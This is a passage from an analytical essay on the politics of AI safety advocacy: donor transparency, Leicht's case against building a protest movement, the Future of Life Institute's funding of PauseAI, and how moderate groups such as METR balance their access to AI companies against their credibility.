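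Allies can also be surprised by what they learn about an organization's leaders. Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* describes a New Jersey resident who was protesting against a data center alongside Humans First. She said she had just learned from a journalist that one of the group's leading figures helped organize the events of January 6, 2021, but she wanted to talk about the data center.

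Separate funders would do more than separate names to keep organizations distinct, but they are hard to find. An institute that refuses Coefficient's grants on principle gives up its most likely source of income. Taking money from several smaller donors would make the institute harder to portray as one funder's creation, but it would have to spend more time writing applications, and those donors may turn out to fund one another.

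Publishing a list of donors shows opponents how organizations are linked, and it may put off donors who want privacy. Secrecy can do more harm. Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* mentions that some child safety groups quit a coalition on AI and children once they realized that OpenAI was funding it. This is one of the few cases in which an organization visibly lost allies because of a discovery about funding.

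Some organizations that favor AI safety have also been secretive about money. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* pointed out that Leading the Future's main committee names all its donors, although an affiliated group does not. Public First, which supports candidates who favor AI safety, pays for some of its election work through an organization that can keep its donors private. Another Transformer newsletter, *AI-driven inflation is a political opportunity*, linked to an article reporting that Public First had hidden its support for a Colorado Democrat by spending through a Latino-focused committee. A group that hides its support this way will find it hard to criticize Innovation Council Action for having anonymous donors.

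The evidence that openness increases trust is indirect. In the Charity Commission's experiment, the chart that made people more willing to donate showed a charity's spending, not its donors, and the participants had no political reason to distrust that charity. A hostile reader might see a donor list only as names to attack. But if they had published one, Encode and the other groups would at least have had a ready answer to O'Leary's question.

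Codes of conduct are the least tested defense. If someone in a group breaks the law, a code such as PauseAI's ban on lawbreaking lets the group show that it prohibited the conduct, but staff have to enforce the code even when that means losing useful people. The chemical industry's shared code seems to have protected its reputation, but AI safety groups have no comparable record. An outside auditor could make a code more convincing but would also need funding.

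### The argument against building a movement

The policy writer Anton Leicht doubts that defenses like these can protect expert organizations from a protest movement that shares their backers. His 2025 essay *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* urges funders to dissociate themselves clearly from attempts to build one. He accepts the research showing that moderate groups can benefit from radical ones, but says this happens only when audiences see the two as clearly distinct. He argues that opponents will connect expert organizations to the movement if the same donors fund both and a training program such as MATS sends people to both. He also expects the public to judge AI safety by the movement's worst moments, because most people know little about the field.

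Leicht also thinks a planned movement would make genuine public support look fake. In 2025, 99 senators voted to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws from a bill. He attributes this partly to populist conservatives, including Bannon, whose opposition persuaded senators that ordinary voters disliked the ban. If safety funders had spent the previous year organizing those voters, the ban's supporters could have dismissed the opposition as paid for by donors. Leicht reported that administration officials were already watching where safety money went and discounting advice from groups that received it.

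His remaining objection is that a mass movement needs a simple, lasting demand, while good AI policy keeps changing. A movement to stop AI at GPT-4's level would have been useless within a couple of years. Road safety campaigners can count deaths and move on from seat belts to speed limits when the numbers justify it, but nobody can count reductions in extinction risk. He therefore expected larger causes, such as jobs or the environment, to take over a safety movement. He preferred narrow groups with their own constituencies, such as Encode, which began as a youth organization.

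Movement organizers reply that no small group of experts has the right to decide who hears about a danger to everyone's family. They argue that politicians won't confront powerful companies without public pressure, that large movements have always needed simple messages, and that people trust their neighbors more than experts. The first point doesn't quite answer Leicht's argument, since he objects to donors and strategists manufacturing a movement, not to citizens joining a debate. But the two are hard to separate in practice, because a volunteer who starts a local group in her kitchen may later need a grant to rent a hall.

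Transformer's article on the firebombing suggested that waiting to build a movement might be dangerous. The AI safety community had raised the alarm before building a broad coalition that could turn people's fear and anger into political action, and the article suggested that violence may have been a foreseeable result. On this view, experts would face guilt by association whether or not they helped build a movement, but they would have more influence over an organized group than over frightened individuals.

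Events since Leicht's essay have shown he was right that officials would use funding links to dismiss safety advocates, and that other causes could dominate a movement. In spring 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a ban on new data centers until Congress had dealt with AI safety, electricity prices and the sharing of AI's economic gains. Transformer's newsletter on AI populism called safety "a very junior partner" in the coalition behind such bills, and noted that Ocasio-Cortez announced the bill without discussing extinction. But safety funders hadn't created the anger about data centers, so refusing to build a movement would not have prevented one from forming, and might have left safety advocates with even less say in it.

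Opponents also linked the narrow groups that Leicht recommended to other people and causes. OpenAI subpoenaed Encode over its supposed ties to Musk, and the Washington Examiner included Encode in an article about links to the left.

### The Future of Life Institute and PauseAI

The Future of Life Institute is PauseAI's largest funder, so their relationship is a reasonable test of Leicht's claim that shared funding spreads damage from one organization to another. PauseAI's budget is little more than 1% of what the institute spends, so ending its support would save the institute almost nothing but could force PauseAI to close.

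An opponent could use the grant to connect PauseAI to much of the field. Jaan Tallinn co-founded the Future of Life Institute, finances the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports the research group FAR.AI, and was an early investor in Anthropic. A diagram linking all these names would be accurate but poor evidence that one person controls them. Tallinn could steer both PauseAI and FAR.AI only if he influenced the institute, the institute influenced PauseAI, and the fund influenced FAR.AI. If each of these had an independent one-in-three chance of being true, the chance of all three would be only about 4%.

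The firebombing was the event most likely to hurt the institute through its grantee, PauseAI. Yet seven months later, leaders of other well-known groups signed the statement against Anthropic alongside the institute's president, Max Tegmark. Private donors or officials may have reacted without saying so, but the public record contains no sign that the link to PauseAI hurt the institute or any group connected to PauseAI through it.

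This is a weaker test than it appears, because the institute is not a moderate group. It organized the 2023 pause letter and campaigns against superintelligence, so few of its admirers would be shocked to learn that it funds protesters. Leicht was more worried about organizations that depend on a reputation for neutral expertise. A grant to PauseAI from METR's main backers would test his argument much better.

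Critics have already made one serious attempt to discredit METR by association. They mostly cited its relationship with Anthropic, its funders' shareholdings and its chief executive's politics. An institute that followed Leicht's advice and avoided every protester would still have been open to those charges.

### Working as a moderate

A moderate organization can get meetings and information that protesters can't. METR would probably not have seen Anthropic's unpublished evidence if its staff had blocked the company's doors. Even PauseAI accepts that people such as Yoshua Bengio have reason to keep some distance from its campaigns. A moderate group may also benefit from the contrast with protesters, provided the audience knows both exist.

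But the same access makes moderates look compromised to people who want stronger action. Faiz Shakir, an adviser to Sanders, accused traditional AI safety groups of "coziness around AI development" and contrasted them with people more committed to a pause. Williams (2026) argued in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the movement had grown too close to AI companies and that "humanists" should take over the lead. These critics want almost the opposite of what Sacks wants, but they object to some of the same ties that Bass does.

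A moderate group therefore can't satisfy everyone by distancing itself from protesters. If it criticizes PauseAI to reassure a Republican official, it may confirm Shakir's suspicion that it is protecting the industry. If it gives up its access to AI companies to satisfy Shakir, it loses the information that made officials want to meet it. It can reduce the first problem by disagreeing with PauseAI's demands without questioning PauseAI's good faith. It can reduce the second by keeping its access and publishing the terms, including whether the companies can stop it from releasing what it finds.
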